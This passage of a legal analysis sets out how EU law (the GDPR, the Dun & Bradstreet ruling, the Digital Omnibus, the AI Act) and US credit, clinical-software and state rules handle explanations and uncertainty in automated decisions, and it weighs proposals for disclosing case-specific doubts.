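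The ruling left the Vienna court to decide CK's own case, but courts throughout the EU must follow the ruling's interpretation of the law, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

The case did not concern the score's uncertainty. The intervals on the expert's list are ranges of input values, not margins of error for the score. For example, ages 25 to 30 would form an interval if everyone in that range received the same number of points. The list of other people's scores would show whether the company applied its rule consistently, but not whether people with those scores paid their bills. To check calibration, CK would also need the payment records.

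### Pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that could affect these rights, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EU institutions are now negotiating them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped this change.

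By May 2026, a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had gone back to describing Article 22 as a right, as the current text does. But the draft adds that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender could then more easily justify letting a program decide alone. The passage doesn't remove the applicant's rights to contest the decision and have it explained.

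The same draft would let organizations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they can demonstrate that the person has an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. The Commission's original version would have treated using the right for purposes other than data protection as abuse. That was riskier for someone like CK, because a company could have argued that she wanted a phone contract rather than better protection of her data.

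EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the final negotiations could begin. The amendments were still proposals in late November, when Duball covered the Commission's plans in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026), so the existing articles apply for now.

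### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates systems by the risk they pose, whether or not they make decisions without a human. It calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. It bans some practices and allows high-risk systems only if they meet detailed requirements. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for purposes listed in Annex III. Assessing a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The insurer's hire-car program probably doesn't, because the only insurance Annex III covers is life and health insurance.

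Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring information about uncertainty. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy deployers can expect, how the provider measured it and which circumstances could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

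But Article 13 entitles the lender, not the loan applicant, to this information. The information also describes the system in general rather than each prediction. A lender may learn from the manual that 90% of a program's predictions are right, but see nothing on screen to show that today's prediction is one of the doubtful ones. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure. If 95 in 100 borrowers repay, a program that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but can't help the lender identify those who won't repay.

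Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer. The article doesn't specify whether the system must show that person a probability, a range or neither.

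Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

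The main advantage of Article 86 of the EU AI Act over the GDPR is that it covers decisions in which a human took part. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, explains that the deployer answers requests for an explanation and the provider has to give it enough information to do so. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the text, shows that the Act leaves existing privacy rights in place. A refused borrower can therefore still rely on the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

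### Did the right to an explanation move too?

In July 2026, the EU postponed much of the AI Act. According to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the requirements for the systems in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 are among the postponed rules.

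The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act took effect on the Act's general application date, 2 August 2026, because the law that delayed other parts of the Act did not delay this one. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95.

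It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6(2), which makes those systems high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A borrower could reply that Article 86 names the annex itself, so it is already clear which systems it covers.

A second problem is that the Act may not apply to some older systems. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, the amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a lender that keeps using an unchanged scoring program refuse to explain its decisions even after 2027. The preamble supports a narrower reading, since it describes the exemption as a way to keep selling existing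 models without new requirements or certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

These are interpretations of the text, and until a court rules on them, someone refused credit by an automated system in the EU has a stronger case under the GDPR than under the AI Act. Enforcement of the AI Act is also uneven. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of a contact point for supervision by the summer of 2026, with three more awaiting final national decisions.

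### Refused credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its credit rules are older and in one respect more demanding. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant she can request them. The duty applies whether a person, a program or both made the decision.

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state their principal reasons for denying credit. A lender can't say only that the applicant fell short of the required credit score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The sample form includes the reason "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

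Suppose the car's owner applies for a loan to pay for the repair. Her credit file shows an unpaid debt, which may belong to someone else with the same name. The lender's program estimates a 40% chance that the debt is hers. It estimates her risk of failing to repay the loan at 30% if the debt is hers and 5% if it isn't, so her overall risk is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%.

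A lender can assess a single loan from a 15% risk estimate alone, but the applicant can't learn from that number that the decision depends on one debt. She can learn this from the specific reason for the decision, even though it contains no probability. If she proves that the debt isn't hers, her estimated risk falls to 5% and she qualifies.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps her do that. When a lender refuses credit because of information in a credit report, it must tell her which agency supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency normally has to investigate within 30 days. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the main factors that lowered it and the range of possible scores. That range is the scale, for example 300 to 850, not a margin of error around her score.

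### Clinical software and state laws

Under a 2016 US law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The law gives developers a reason to explain recommendations to doctors, because they can then avoid being regulated as device makers, but it gives patients no right to an explanation.

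The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but it recommends describing the software's logic, data and validation results in plain language. It also recommends showing the doctor relevant unknowns in the patient's case, such as missing or unexpected data. This comes closer to disclosing uncertainty about a single answer than any of the credit rules do. The earlier guidance called for a list of options, but the revision allows software to give a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate.

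Some states have adopted broader rules. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will cover businesses that use automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Consumers will be able to ask how the technology processed their data, what the outcome was and how the business used the output. Businesses may withhold trade secrets, and the regulations don't cover decisions by a human who knows how to interpret the output, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently.

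Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. As passed, it required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far the AI had contributed to it, and to let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to rework it, so the current requirements may differ from the 2024 text.

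### Would an average or one wide range be enough?

None of the rulings above concerns a forecast with two peaks, so the answers in this table are analysis of the rules' wording.

| Rule | Average alone | One wide range alone | What the rule seems to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No | No | How the program used the person's data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Possibly | Possibly | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output |
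| AI Act, Article 14 | Doubtful | Doubtful | A display that the overseer can interpret and override |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit rules | No | No | The principal reasons for the refusal |
| US clinical software exemption | No | No | A basis that the doctor can review |
| California regulations | No | No | The logic, the outcome and how the business used the output |

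In the earlier hire-car refusal, the insurer's program predicted an average of 6.8 weeks, and the limit was 6. The central 95% interval for that forecast runs from about 1.2 to 11.7 weeks. If the insurer writes "we predicted 6.8 weeks", it gives the owner a result without explaining it. Giving her the interval helps even less, because it includes the 6-week limit and so doesn't show why she was refused.

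Assuming Article 22 applies, the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires the insurer to explain the procedure it actually used. If the program weighted a short repair against a long one, an honest description would have to mention both, so the duty to give reasons would indirectly cover the two peaks. But if the program learned from past claims to predict 6.8 weeks directly, there might be no separate scenarios to describe, and the insurer could satisfy the duty without revealing that a repair of about 6.8 weeks is very unlikely.

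The owner faces another difficulty because the Court's ruling concerns the use of personal data, and the decisive fact in her claim is the workshop's stock. EU law defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identifiable person, so she could argue that a stock figure used to decide her claim relates to her. The insurer could reply that the figure relates to the workshop, not to her. If the insurer is right, it might only have to explain how it used her car model and choice of workshop.

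The AI Act's rules for deployers are less clear. If a provider knows that its credit scores often average two very different possibilities, a lender could hardly interpret the scores correctly from instructions that leave this out. But a warning in the manual might satisfy Article 13, even if the screen shows only "15%". Article 14 offers a better argument for showing both possibilities on the screen, because an employee who sees only "15%" has no reason to check whose debt it is.

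The outcome is clearer for credit in the United States, where Regulation B already bars lenders from giving an inadequate score as the reason for a refusal. The lender therefore can't cite "15%" or "between 5% and 30%" and has to name the unpaid debt. It doesn't have to tell the applicant that its own program had estimated that the debt was probably someone else's, though that fact would most encourage her to challenge the refusal.

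A doctor could meet the same problem with a patient who might have either of two infections. Suppose software predicted a hospital stay of 2 days for one infection and 10 for the other. If it showed her only the average of 5.2 days, she couldn't review the basis for that number. If a missing blood test would distinguish the infections, the FDA's advice on unknowns suggests that the software should tell her so. Because both diagnoses are plausible, it's unclear whether the FDA's new allowance for a single recommendation would apply.

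### Proposals to make uncertainty a duty

Bhatt and colleagues argued that transparency should include uncertainty as well as reasons. Some authorities have taken small steps in that direction. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, has advised organizations to record an AI system's inferences about people as statistically informed guesses rather than facts. A lender following this advice wouldn't record as fact that an applicant "will not repay", but its file wouldn't show how reliable the guess was.

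In the US, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores but required written warnings to accompany them. One warning is that the scores come from group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.

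A fixed warning is easy to enforce because a court only has to check that it is there. But the warning is the same whether a person's file is complete or half empty, so it can't help a judge tell a reliable score from an unreliable one.

Legislators could instead require organizations to publish a record of past performance, such as how many people with a predicted risk of 15% failed to repay. The record would show how well calibrated the predictions were, and an outside auditor could check it. But a lender that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10% never learns whether the people it scored at 15% would have repaid, so its record would lack evidence about the people who want to contest a refusal.

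The law could also require disclosure about the individual case. Kirchhof and colleagues propose that chatbots name the possibilities and what would settle them. Under a similar rule for lending, the lender would have to disclose any unresolved fact that could reverse its decision: "We were not sure whether the debt on your file is yours. If it is not, we would have lent to you." This would extend the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice already accepts. It would also be easier to apply than a general duty to disclose uncertainty, since the lender could leave out any doubt that wouldn't change the outcome.

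### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Information overload is the objection with the most support in existing law. The Court of Justice rejected formulas and step-by-step descriptions because people couldn't take them in, and Regulation B's commentary discourages long lists of reasons. Requiring a density curve with every refusal would create the same problem. More text can also make people trust an answer more without judging it better, as several of the experiments on displayed reasoning found. But the objection applies to long disclosures, and the two sentences about the debt are shorter than most refusal letters.

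Companies may also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Telling a customer that a debt might belong to someone else reveals almost nothing about a scoring formula. Exact thresholds reveal more, because a competitor who collected enough of them could start to reconstruct the model. The procedure from the *Dun & Bradstreet* case would suit both, since the company can show the disputed details to a court or authority without first giving them to the customer.

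False precision is harder to deal with. A law can require a company to print a 95% interval, but it can't make the interval accurate. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, language models' 95% intervals contained the true figure less than half the time. If a chatbot provider had to print such intervals, users would see an official-looking range that was far too narrow, and a plain statement that the system is unsure might serve them better. A law that requires companies to state a probability therefore also needs to require them to test it against outcomes, which is practical for thousands of similar repairs but not for an unusual question asked once.

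Some companies would try to satisfy the rule without informing anyone. An insurer that had to give a range could write "0 to 52 weeks" on every claim and almost never be wrong. A regulator could discourage this by scoring ranges on how narrow they are as well as how often they contain the actual outcome, or by using a proper scoring rule for probabilities. It would also need to check results separately for groups such as owners of rare cars or borrowers with short credit histories.

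Customers can game a disclosure. If a lender reveals that paying off a debt would change its decision, an applicant who pays it off has probably become a safer borrower. If it instead reveals that a different job title would have been enough, she can change the title on her form without changing her risk. Lenders sometimes give this as a reason for secrecy, but secrecy only hides the weakness of a score that depends on a job title anyone can edit. The objection is weak against disclosing a doubt about a fact, such as whether a debt is hers, because she has to show whose debt it is and can't remove the doubt by rewording her form.
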